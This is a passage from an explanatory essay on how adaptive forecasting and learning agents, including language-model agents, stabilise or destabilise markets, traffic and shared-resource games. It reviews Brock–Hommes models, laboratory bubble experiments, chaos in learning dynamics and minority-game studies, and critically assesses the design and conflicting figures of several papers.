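With half of the farmers naive, the growth factor is about −0.40, and a disturbance fades within a few periods. With 99.3% naive, it is about −1.33, so the price swings between too high and too low by a growing amount. Disturbances grow when more than 87% of farmers are naive. Calm prices make careful forecasting unprofitable, so farmers switch to the naive rule until too few careful forecasters remain to keep prices stable.

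Farmers return to the perfect forecast when prices swing widely. Before subtracting its cost, a perfect forecast earns more than a naive one by 0.675 times the squared price change, so it pays for itself once the price moves by more than about $1.22 between periods. In this example, the price keeps alternating between about 48 cents above its resting level and 48 cents below, while 13% of the farmers pay for forecasts. If β rises above about 5.8, the swings also vary in size. In *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Hommes (2005) plots a market where buyers respond half as strongly to price and a β of 5 already produces chaos.

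The price in the example would have settled if β had been below about 1.9. Hommes treats a high β as high rationality, because it means agents pick the better method more reliably. By that standard, the market in the example is less stable when farmers are more rational.

In the extreme case, β is infinite and all the farmers use last period's best method. A gap of 10 cents between the price and its resting level grows for seven periods to about 82 cents. Everybody then buys the perfect forecast, and the price returns to its resting level in one step. It would stay there if nothing disturbed it, but by then everybody has gone back to the free method, so the next small shock sets off another growing gap.

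This instability arises only if accurate forecasts cost something. If C is 0, at least half of the farmers always use the perfect forecast, and the price settles for any β and any slopes of supply and demand. This favours dampening, because AI could make good forecasts very cheap. But as long as forecasts cost something, the share of naive farmers when the price is at rest depends on β times C. If forecasts cost a tenth as much and agents switch ten times as readily, the market is exactly as unstable as before, although the swings would be smaller, at about 15 cents instead of 48.

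### Fundamentalists and trend followers

A year later Brock and Hommes applied the idea to an asset market, which Hommes also reviews. Fundamentalists now pay C for their research, while trend followers pay nothing and expect the next gap between price and value to be g times the last one. If R is 1 plus the interest rate, the growth factor is

k = (share of trend followers) × g / R

When g is 1.2, R is 1.1 and C is 1, k passes 1 at a β of about 2.4. At a β of 3.6, trend followers make up 97% of the market at rest, and k is 1.06.

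When β is between 2.4 and roughly 3.3, the price settles above or below fundamental value, depending on where it started. At higher values of β, it cycles around one of these levels, and small shocks can move it from a period of overpricing to one of underpricing.

Friedman expected traders like these trend followers to lose their money and disappear. In the model they survive because fundamentalists have to pay for research even when it gains them little. Hommes reports that letting traders judge each method by a longer record of profits doesn't help. Free research doesn't necessarily help either. When fundamentalists with no costs compete against permanent optimists and permanent pessimists, and traders switch between groups very readily, prices repeat a four-period cycle in which all three groups earn the same average profit, so none goes broke.

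So free information always calms the farm market but may not calm the asset market. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because the experts know different things. The farmers' perfect forecast accounts for what the naive farmers will do. The fundamentalists know what the asset is worth but ignore the other traders, so they can't predict a price that those traders also affect. Even if they could predict what the other traders would do, the asset market might not calm down. The informed traders in De Long and colleagues' model could predict the trend followers, and they used this to buy before them.

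### What people do when they only have to forecast

Economists in Amsterdam built a laboratory market around the same kind of price equation. In this learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict prices, and a computer makes the trades that would be best if their predictions were right. Hommes and colleagues published the main experiments in 2005 and 2008. Anufriev and Hommes reanalysed all 20 markets in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (2012).

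Each market had six people, who played advisers to pension funds for 50 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. The price was

p(t) = (average forecast of p(t+1) + 3) / 1.05

plus a little noise in the 2005 version. Participants had to look two periods ahead, because they forecast the price for period t+1 before they had seen the price for period t. They earned up to 50 cents a period, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. They knew the dividend and the interest rate, and they knew that higher forecasts meant more demand. They didn't know the equation or each other's forecasts.

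In four markets from 2005, forecasts could not exceed 100 and there were no other traders. The price converged to 60 in one of them and swung widely in the other three. In ten further markets, a program traded as a fundamentalist, with a weight that rose with the mispricing but never exceeded 25%. Seven of these had a fundamental value of 60. Their swings were smaller, yet the same set-up led to slow convergence in two markets, lasting swings in two and fading swings in another two. (In the seventh, somebody probably typed 5.25 instead of 55.25.)

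For the 2008 experiment, the researchers removed the program and the noise, and raised the limit on forecasts to 1,000 without telling participants about it. In five of the six markets, prices rose to as much as 15 times fundamental value. Prices began to fall when forecasts hit the limit; the groups, like the booksellers' bots, had set no maximum themselves.

A small difference in how strongly participants extrapolate price changes could separate calm markets from runaway ones. Many participants forecast the last price plus γ times its last change, with γ between 0.4 and 1.3. If all six participants use the same γ, price swings shrink when γ is below 1.05 and grow when it is above. At 1.3, they grow by about 11% a period.

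### When a shared mistake pays

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compared two forecasting markets, one with positive feedback and one with negative feedback, and kept almost everything else the same. Both markets had an equilibrium of 60, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later reused them. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports that 78 people took part across 13 markets.

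If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5 under positive feedback and 50.5 under negative feedback. Under the scoring rule of the asset experiments, six people who all forecast 70 would earn over 99% of the maximum in the positive market and nothing in the negative one, even though 70 is equally far from the fundamental value in both.

*Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) describes a typical market with each kind of feedback. With negative feedback, the six people's forecasts took about ten periods to converge. This gave the price time to approach 60, so the forecasts converged there. With positive feedback, the forecasts converged faster, within two or three periods, but at a price of around 30, and the price then drifted slowly around 60 without settling.

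Positive feedback doesn't always prevent convergence. In a number-guessing game, the winner is typically whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds. A higher average raises the target, so this is positive feedback too. But guesses usually converge quickly when the game is repeated, as Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) note in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games as models of financial markets*. One likely reason is that the feedback is weaker. If everyone repeats the last result, the distance from equilibrium halves in under two rounds in the two-thirds game, compared with 14 in Heemeijer and colleagues' positive market. A higher interest rate similarly weakens the feedback in the asset experiments.

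### Modelling how people change their minds

Anufriev and Hommes wanted one explanation for all three price patterns. They looked first at individuals and found that simple rules based on the last price, its last change and the person's own last forecast described 63 of the 84 participants from 2005 well. Some participants visibly changed rules. One used the last price as the forecast until period 24 and then started following the trend.

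Their heuristic switching model uses four rules:

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 65% of the last price plus 35% of the rule's own previous forecast |
| Weak trend | last price plus 0.4 times its last change |
| Strong trend | last price plus 1.3 times its last change |
| Anchor and adjust | midpoint of the last price and the average past price, plus the last change |

Each rule has a score, which falls with its squared errors:

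new score = −(latest error)² + 0.7 × old score

The rule's share of the market then changes according to

new share = 0.9 × old share + 0.1 × exp(0.4 × score) / (sum of exp(0.4 × score) over all four rules)

The 0.9 means only a tenth of the people reconsider their rule in any period. Suppose there are only two rules, each with half of the market and no past errors, and the strong-trend rule's forecast is off by 1 while the adaptive rule's is off by 3. Of the people who reconsider, 96% choose the strong-trend rule, so its share rises from 50% to about 55%.

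That small gain matters because it also changes the price. With more trend followers, the price moves more like a trend, so the trend rule forecasts better and attracts more people. The adaptive rule also makes its own forecasts more accurate, because it smooths the price and predicts smooth prices well. In one market from 2008, the strong-trend rule's share in the model rose above 90% before the price reached the limit. When the trend broke, the rule missed the turn and its share collapsed. With negative feedback, Hommes finds that the adaptive rule wins, because following a trend produces poor forecasts.

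When Anufriev and Hommes chose the model's three learning parameters separately for each market, it predicted the next price better than any single rule in 19 of the 20 markets. In the markets they report in detail, the assumption that everyone forecasts fundamental value gave the worst predictions. They also fitted the model to all but the last six or seven periods, then used it to predict those. On average it beat a standard statistical forecast, though in markets where prices swung up and down, it could predict the swings too early or too late.

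But predicting one period ahead is a fairly easy test, since the model is given the true prices up to that point and its four rules came from participants in these experiments. Simulating all 50 periods is harder. Anufriev and Hommes reproduced the three patterns, but not the exact timing and size of the swings, and they had to give each market different starting shares of each rule. For fading swings, for example, 66% of the market had to start with the strong-trend rule. The model therefore explains why a pattern continues better than it explains why one group of students falls into it and another doesn't.

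### More people, faster bubbles

One or two reckless forecasters could make prices run away in a market of six, but individual mistakes might cancel out in a larger group. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues tested this in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (2019) by repeating the 2008 design in seven markets of 21 to 32 people each.

Six of the seven markets with large groups had large bubbles. In the five most typical of these, the first bubble peaked after 13 to 16 periods, compared with 22 to 38 in the small groups. Mispricing was also higher on average in the large groups, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the six markets with bubbles, the whole group shared between 56% and 69% of the squared forecast error, so that part did not cancel out.

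In those five markets, more than 60% of the participants apparently discovered the price limit of 1,000 during the first bubble. A price with a ceiling can't grow forever, so by backward induction it should have gone straight to the fundamental value of 60. Instead, it crashed and then rose again four to six times per market. The peaks got lower each time, perhaps because people had learned to expect a crash, but in four of the five markets the price ended up near 300, five times the fundamental value.

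Some of this may come from the instructions, which said that the first prices would probably lie between 0 and 100. Many people started at around 50, below fundamental value, so the first prices were a little higher than their forecasts and looked like the beginning of a trend. Before seeing any price, 132 of the 182 participants forecast a rise from period 1 to period 2. The same hint seems to have helped in the one calm market, where almost half of the group never forecast more than 100. The price there turned down before reaching 100 and later settled at around 55.

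One participant noticed that following the trend earned her nothing while the price was soaring, so she began to forecast zero to try to stop the bubble. If everyone else forecast 500, this would lower the price by about 4% in her market of 24, compared with about 17% in a group of six. Opposing the bubble cost her almost nothing because she was already earning nothing, a position few real traders are in.

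Earlier in the same market, two of the 24 people had forecast 0 or 1 for two or three periods, and a small bubble reversed. Two people could be enough because they only had to start a fall in the price, which trend followers then amplify just as they amplify a rise. A much bigger bubble soon followed.

### Does the feedback matter more than the forecaster?

These experiments suggest that the type of feedback may matter more than how clever the agents are, and there is a good argument for this. Suppose that five people in Heemeijer and colleagues' market forecast 70, and a sixth knows this and the price equation. Under positive feedback, her exactly correct forecast would be 69.4, which is almost the same as the others' and makes the price less than 0.1 lower than if she had also forecast 70. Under negative feedback, it would be 53.2, which raises the price from 50.5 to 53.2, more than a quarter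 of the way back to 60.

A bubble can form in the asset experiments even if everyone forecasts perfectly. If everyone expects the price's gap above 60 to grow by 5% a period, the price equation makes it grow at exactly that rate. But at that rate a price 15 above 60 would take more than 80 periods to reach the limit, so the participants' bubbles, which grew much faster, were not of this kind.

The experiments don't support the stronger claim, though, because they varied the feedback but not the participants' ability. Comparing the two requires varying both. Saxena and colleagues varied the agents and found that different forecasters can produce different outcomes under identical feedback. The behaviour of 15 language models in the 2008 market ranged from steady agreement on fundamental value to bubbles like those of people.

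Ability also helps more when everyone has it. If all six people in the positive market knew the equation and trusted each other to use it, they would forecast 60 at once and earn more. In the large groups, people in the calm market earned €7.75 on average, while averages in the bubble markets were between €0.77 and €2.14. But nobody could earn more by forecasting 60 alone, since a person who does that while the others forecast 500 earns nothing.

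Another objection is that the participants never traded. They couldn't buy early, bet against the price or run out of money, and they earned nothing for recognising a bubble unless they also timed its end. The pay rule seems to reward following the crowd. Bao and colleagues reply that this rule is mathematically equivalent to paying people their risk-adjusted trading profit. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which participants chose their own trades and earned the profits, and bubbles formed even more easily.

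They also cite a much larger classroom experiment, in which 244 to 310 students per market traded with each other over eight weeks. The asset had a limited life, and the students saw its fundamental value in every round. Every market had a large bubble and a crash.

Trading therefore doesn't seem to remove the problem, but it can give some participants a reason to act against it. A trader with enough cash and patience can profit from knowing that an asset priced at 500 is worth 60, while a forecaster paid only for predicting the next price cannot. An AI agent in the same market would be in the forecaster's position if its owner rewarded it for predicting the next price accurately.

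## When every agent learns from the others, does behaviour converge?

The Amsterdam forecasters seemed to switch among a handful of simple rules. Game theorists ask more broadly whether agents that keep adjusting their choices to what the others do will all eventually stop changing. The obvious stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely. Economists have often defended the concept by saying that players will eventually reach an equilibrium.

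### Where learning settles

Learning settles most reliably in potential games, where any move that helps the agent making it also improves a single quantity shared by everyone. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has cars. Seven drivers are on road A and three on road B. The shared quantity is the sum of the numbers from 1 to the number of cars on each road, added across both roads, which gives 28 + 6 = 34. A driver who moves from A to B cuts her trip from seven minutes to four, and the total also falls by three, to 31. The total can't fall forever, so drivers who move one at a time, and only to shorten their own trips, must eventually stop, here with five on each road.

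But if all seven drivers on A move at once, road B has ten cars and the total rises to 55. The guarantee holds only if drivers move one at a time or in small steps.

A weaker guarantee holds in every game if all agents use "regret matching", a procedure from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Each agent works out how much better it would have done by using another action in place of its current one, and switches with a probability proportional to that regret. The long-run frequencies of the agents' joint choices then approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent receives a signal for what to do, as drivers do from a traffic light, and no agent gains by disobeying if the others obey.

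Frequencies don't record the order of events, though. If everyone keeps alternating between the left road one week and the right road the next, the average is an even split, but one road is jammed every day. In its review of earlier work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists cases in which averages settle while day-to-day play cycles or is chaotic.

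In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, some modified methods make day-to-day play settle too. Suppose one agent chooses a number x, another chooses y, and the first pays the second x times y dollars. At equilibrium, both choose zero. If each changes its number by half of the other's, in whichever direction helps it, their distance from zero grows by about 12% a round, because each responds to a position that the other is already leaving. In the extra-gradient method, each agent first calculates where such a step would take them both, then moves from its original position in response to the calculated one. With this method, the distance shrinks by about 10% a round.

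### Two roads and a limit on the speed of learning

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study what happens when a large crowd of drivers adjusts all at once. Travel time on each of two roads is proportional to its traffic. If a share x of the drivers takes road 1 today, tomorrow's share is

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the share at which both roads are equally fast. The number a sets the size of the correction. It rises with the speed of learning and with total traffic, because more cars mean bigger delays to react to. For instance, if a is 10, b is 0.5 and 60% of drivers took road 1, the odds of choosing it fall by a factor of 2.7, and only 36% take it the next day.

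Near the balanced split, each day's deviation is 1 − ab(1 − b) times the last. Deviations therefore die out only while a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 if b is 0.5 and about 9.5 if b is 0.7. The formula gives these shares of drivers on road 1:

| b | a | Start | Next five days | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 60% | 45, 52, 49, 51, 50 | settles at 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 36, 70, 24, 81, 16 | alternates between 86% and 14% |
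| 0.7 | 8 | 50% | 83, 63, 75, 67, 72 | settles at 70% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 50% | 96, 27, almost 100, 75, 58 | no visible pattern |

The long-run average share is exactly 50% in both rows. But if a trip takes 20 minutes when traffic is balanced, the average trip in the second row takes 30 minutes, because most drivers are on the crowded road every day. As *a* grows, the average trip time approaches 40 minutes, the same as if everyone used one road.

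The last row is chaotic. If 50.1% of drivers start on road 1 instead of 50%, the two runs stay within five percentage points of each other for 18 days. On day 22, one has 80% of the drivers on road 1 and the other has 27%. Chotibut and colleagues prove that chaos always appears when a is large enough, unless b is exactly 0.5, in which case there is only the two-day cycle. The average share still converges to b.

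Drivers could make smaller corrections over time, as the standard guarantees for this kind of learning require. But if traffic grows fast enough, *a* still stays above the limit. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that populations mixing fast and slow learners can also become chaotic, even though everyone wants to avoid congestion.

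Whether these drivers amplify a disturbance depends on which drivers they are compared with. When a is 10, they make traffic much less steady than drivers who never change roads, but slightly steadier than drivers who always take yesterday's faster road, who would all be on one road each day.

### Chaos in games of conflict

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that two players who each respond to the frequencies of the other's past moves can cycle forever. Each phase of the cycle lasts longer than the one before, so those frequencies never converge either.

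In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in rock-paper-scissors when two players gradually shift towards moves that have done better than average. If ties score zero, their strategies follow regular loops around the equilibrium. If a tie scores 0.25 for one player and -0.25 for the other, strategies become chaotic from some starting points and stay regular from others very close by. On average, the players still earn the equilibrium payoff, but with larger gains and losses along the way. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Wang, Xu and Zhou also observed persistent cycles in groups of people playing the game in a laboratory.

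These could be peculiarities of one game. To find out how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs of two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Players score every move by the payoff it would have brought:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest expected payoff

They then choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). α measures how fast players forget, and β measures how strongly they act on a difference in scores. If one move's payoff is always 1 higher than another's, its lead in score levels off at 1/α, and players end up choosing it exp(β/α) times as often. That is 2.7 times as often when α and β are both 0.01, and 148 times as often when α is 0.002 and β is still 0.01.

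Chaos was common when α/β was small, meaning players had long memories or reacted strongly, and when the game was not close to zero-sum. Play converged when players forgot quickly and their interests were almost directly opposed. This convergence is a weak argument for clever agents, because forgetful players settle partly by never committing strongly to any move. In the chaotic games, calm periods alternated with bursts of large changes in payoffs, much as they do in financial markets.

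Adding players makes convergence rarer. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculate that as the number of players grows, the range of settings in which they reliably reach a single resting point shrinks towards nothing. Outside that range, they find that long memories mostly produce chaos when players' payoffs conflict, but lead to one of several resting points when payoffs tend to rise and fall together.

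However, adding players doesn't always make behaviour more chaotic. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players, one simple adjustment rule leads them to an equilibrium in almost every game that has an equilibrium where nobody randomises. The result doesn't cover games without such an equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors, and even where it applies, players may take a very long time to get there. Still, it shows that the way agents adjust matters as well as their number.

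### Two kinds of unpredictability

A system's Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which small differences in its starting state grow. In a chaotic system the exponent is positive, so the unavoidable error in measuring the starting state grows until long-range forecasts fail, even if the forecaster knows the exact equations.

Short-term forecasts may still be easy. The two-road system has only one variable, x, so plotting each day's share against the next day's gives a single curve. Even in the chaotic row of the table, that curve predicts the next day's traffic very well, though it can't predict traffic a month ahead.

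The chaos that Galla and Farmer describe often involves many quantities that change independently. If two quantities matter and each has ten levels, finding a past situation similar to today's takes about 100 records. With 20 quantities, it takes about 100 billion billion. Galla and Farmer conjecture that in some games no learning method could overcome this, so any learners would end up in such chaos. If they are right, more capable agents wouldn't make these games predictable.

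### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Milionis and colleagues prove that no learning process can guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game. They show that in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, every process has starting points from which play fails to converge to equilibrium, under their definition of convergence. In some similar games, no process can guarantee even an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than about 9% of the payoff range by changing strategy.

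The theorem applies narrowly, because it covers only deterministic processes with no memory beyond the players' current strategies. A language-model agent usually has some randomness and often a record of past rounds. The exact version of the theorem also relies on a game with unusual numerical coincidences and a strict definition of convergence.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that suitable processes do exist when there are no such coincidences. For example, the players can pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they must first find the equilibrium, and computer scientists believe no fast method can do this in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any process that always converges will include steps that are similarly hard to compute. This would limit AI agents too, but only in the hardest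 games. The two-road game is easy to solve, and its drivers miss the equilibrium only because they overreact.

### Would a smarter driver slow down?

A driver who understood the two-road game, rather than just learning fast, could see that everyone's overreaction causes the swings, and could react less. In this game, that would also shorten her own trips. When each road alternates between 86% and 14% of the drivers, those who keep adjusting average 30 minutes a trip. A driver who stays on one road spends 34 minutes one day and six the next, an average of 20.

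If more than a fifth of the drivers stopped adjusting, split evenly between the roads, the swings would die out. The gain from not adjusting shrinks as the swings do, so selfish drivers would have a reason to make traffic just barely stable, but little reason to add a safety margin. If traffic then grew, the swings would return until more drivers stopped adjusting.

A driver who can predict the cycle can do even better by taking the emptier road every day and arriving in six minutes. This steadies traffic too. In the same equations, when a is 10, the swings end if about 5% of drivers have perfect foresight and allow for one another's choices. When a is 20, about 21% must do so. Once traffic is even, these drivers do no better than anyone else, so if foresight cost money, they might stop paying for it, like the farmers in Brock and Hommes's market.

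Both options work because drivers benefit from avoiding the crowd when roads are congested. In a bubble, agents can use the same foresight to buy before the crowd does. The calculation also assumes that the foresighted drivers can predict each other. If they all use yesterday's pattern to pick the road that should be empty, they will fill it.

Sato and colleagues consider two players who can each extrapolate from the other's behaviour. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, because an opponent could exploit any regular cycle. If they are right, greater intelligence would remove the regular swings, which are easiest to see and correct, but might leave irregular ones in their place.

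### Language models as learners

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports an experiment in which 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose between two equally good roads for 40 rounds. The researchers gave some agents the full transcript of earlier rounds, including the agents' own reasoning, and gave others a short table of results.

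Under both formats, each road had about nine agents on average. But with full transcripts, the emptier road typically had only about 15% of the agents in a given round, so the group was swinging between the roads. With the table, the emptier road had about 40%, fairly close to an even split. Agents also changed roads less often when they saw only their own results. The same model could produce large swings or fairly steady traffic, depending on how its designer formatted its memory. Goodyear and colleagues suspect that full transcripts made agents short-sighted.

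Convergence sometimes left the agents worse off. With a third road added, agents that saw a table of their own regrets converged almost completely on that road, as theory predicts. At that equilibrium, each agent loses 360 points per trip, compared with 300 without the road.

There is also a theoretical case for convergence. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that language models can meet the conditions for eventually playing close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game. If the aim is only an equilibrium of the single-round game, learning to predict the other agents' next moves and choosing a good response is enough. But a market may crash long before its agents have learned to predict each other.

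Experiments show more varied behaviour. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that, in games where agents could gain by working together, language models tended to cooperate instead of converging to the Nash equilibrium. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reviews two studies in which models playing rock-paper-scissors favoured some moves over others, a bias that an opponent could exploit.

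*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that the same underlying model can keep prices high, settle near the Nash equilibrium, undercut its rivals or fall into a recurring price pattern, depending on its instructions, memory and opponents. If Sato and colleagues are right, the recurring patterns should disappear once rival agents learn to exploit them. Pairing such an agent with increasingly capable opponents could test this and show whether prices then settle or become erratic.

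## Does smarter competition for a scarce resource reduce overload?

If drivers all predict that the same road will be empty, they will fill it, and the same can happen wherever agents compete for something with a fixed capacity. The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this into a well-known puzzle in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if 60 or fewer go. If everyone forecasts that 40 will go, all 100 do, and if everyone forecasts 80, nobody does. Any forecast that everyone shares and acts on will therefore be wrong, however careful it was.

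People could do fairly well without forecasting at all. If each goes with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, attendance averages 60 and typically misses that by about five. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, which Neil Johnson wrote with Dhwanil Mori, gives a formula that also covers people whose choices are related:

variance of attendance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of people, p is each person's probability of going, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's choices. A ρ of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any pair of people, but it increases the typical miss from 5 to 12. If ρ is slightly negative because people tend to avoid each other, attendance is steadier than it would be if everyone flipped a coin. Whether adaptive agents produce steadier attendance than coin-flippers therefore depends largely on whether learning makes their choices more or less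 alike.

### Memory and the size of the crowd

Challet and Zhang simplified Arthur's puzzle in their 1997 paper *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent remembers which side won in each of the last m rounds and has a few strategies. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose for every possible record of those m rounds. In each round, the agent uses the strategy that would have won most often so far.

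Suppose 101 agents have two random tables each. If they ignored the tables and flipped coins, an average of 46 or 47 would win each round, out of a possible 50. With a memory of one round (m = 1), only four different tables exist, so about 44 agents have the one with the best record, and they all use it. For the sides to be as even as possible, 6 of the other 57 agents would have to join those 44 and 51 would have to choose the opposite side. With a longer memory there are many more possible tables, so fewer agents make the same choice together.

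Savit, Manuca and Riolo found in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* that groups with too few possible strategies do worse than groups that choose at random. No agent in them can beat random guessing, because the agents have already exploited every pattern their strategies could detect. Groups with many possible strategies do better than random, and they do best when the number of strategies is at the transition between the two regimes.

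According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, agents with memory length m coordinate better than chance when 2^(m+1) is roughly the number of agents times the number of tables each one has. With two tables each, 101 agents need an m of six or seven, and 1,001 agents need about ten. So a longer memory can make a worse-than-random group better than random, but adding agents with the same memory can reverse the improvement. The designer can also keep coordination almost optimal at nearly all group sizes by choosing which tables agents may draw from.

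This suggests that adaptation helps in a simple setting where nobody has to plan ahead. But a longer memory helps these agents by making them more varied, and more capable AI agents won't necessarily be more varied.

### Seven small language models

Johnson tested language models on a similar problem in March 2026. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them, and an overload occurred when more tried than it could serve. The agents used six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with two agents sharing one model. The models had 124 million to 410 million parameters. They are tiny and old by current standards, but Johnson argues that cars and medical devices without a reliable internet connection would run models of about this size.

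The models didn't reason about the problem. Each received a string of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Outside code added up the probabilities of all the digits that the resource could handle, giving a forecast x that there would be room. It then calculated the agent's chance of trying:

chance of trying = d × x + (1 − d) × (1 − x)

The number d is the agent's disposition. If x is 0.3, an agent with a d of 1 follows its forecast and tries 30% of the time, while an agent with a d of 0 acts against its forecast and tries 70% of the time.

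Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Agents try at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population.
2. Agents share one model and adjust their dispositions in response to results.
3. Agents have different models and always follow their forecasts.
4. Agents have different models and adjust their dispositions.
5. Agents do the same as at level 4, but also sense each other's dispositions and form groups.

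He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2, and ran the other three for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at each capacity. When capacity was below about half the population, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded. Populations of 11 and 15 agents showed the same crossover.

Grouping reduced overloads when the resource was scarce. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group, which limited how many moved together. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population but increased them by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

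At a capacity of 1, level 5 overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet its followers won 84.2% of their rounds. Johnson concludes that some individuals benefit greatly while the system fails.

### How much of the crossover comes from the design?

A designer sets the level 1 agents' probability of trying to the correct value, which requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents. The agents at the higher levels have neither number, although the outside code uses the capacity to turn their forecasts into a chance of trying. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software, but that software would do well only if it were given both numbers.

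The starting dispositions also make a crossover near one half likely. They are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average 0.5. If all seven models made the same forecast, the average chance of trying would be 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which is always 0.5. On average, 3.5 agents would try, whatever the capacity and whatever the models predicted. Seven fair coins would do the same, and the binomial formula gives these overload rates:

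| Capacity | Level 1 (probability matched to capacity) | Seven fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse than level 1 up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 onwards, much like Johnson's most sophisticated agents. The resemblance can't explain every detail, because the models' forecasts differ and the dispositions change over time, and it doesn't explain the effect of grouping. But two opposing groups of equal size also average about one half, and Johnson reports that only three or four level 5 agents typically try even when there is room for more. Starting with random dispositions, as he did in a further check, wouldn't remove the problem if they also averaged about 0.5.

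The experiment shows that agents whose total demand barely responds to capacity will overload a small resource and rarely overload a large one. It is much weaker evidence that sophistication causes this, because outside code adjusts the agents' dispositions by small random amounts and forms the groups under a loyalty rule, while the models themselves never change. Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups on their own.

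The winners' gains are also doubtful, because an agent scores a win if it holds back during an overload. At a capacity of 1, agents got the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds. The followers therefore won mostly by staying away, and an agent that stayed away in every round of those runs would have won even more often. In one of Johnson's examples, a hospital ward where devices share a wireless channel, a heart monitor would gain little from a win it scored by not trying to send an alert.

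### Do larger models overload more?

Johnson cites his work with Mori as evidence that the problem isn't limited to small models. Mori and Johnson put three or four commercial models in each group and told them the capacity and the number of players. In groups of four with a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies. Players who chose by flipping a coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

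Both figures are bad, but capability may not explain the difference between them. The 43 runs also varied in the personalities the researchers assigned to agents and in how they added randomness, and the paper gives no margins of error for the comparison. Personality made a much larger difference than model size. In groups of three large models with a capacity of 1, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimists in 89%, so a few more optimists among the larger models could account for the whole gap.

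With an overload rate of 72.5%, the larger models must have tried to use the resource too often. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so if agents tried half the time on average, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds, however closely their choices were correlated. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning leads agents to act together, but that alone can't explain the rate. Trying too often is a simpler fault than acting together, and perhaps easier to fix.

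The paper's figures also conflict. Overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, so the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper puts 19 of the 20 large-model agents from groups of four in a category whose members took part in overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. The figures may come from different sets of runs, but if not, one of them must be wrong. The experiment needs repeating with matched personalities before anyone relies on it.

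### When today's use reduces tomorrow's supply

In these games, an overload in one round doesn't reduce capacity in the next. In fisheries and energy reserves, heavy use does reduce later supply, because it leaves less to regrow. In the 2024 GovSim experiments by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve such a resource. Newer models still fail under some conditions.

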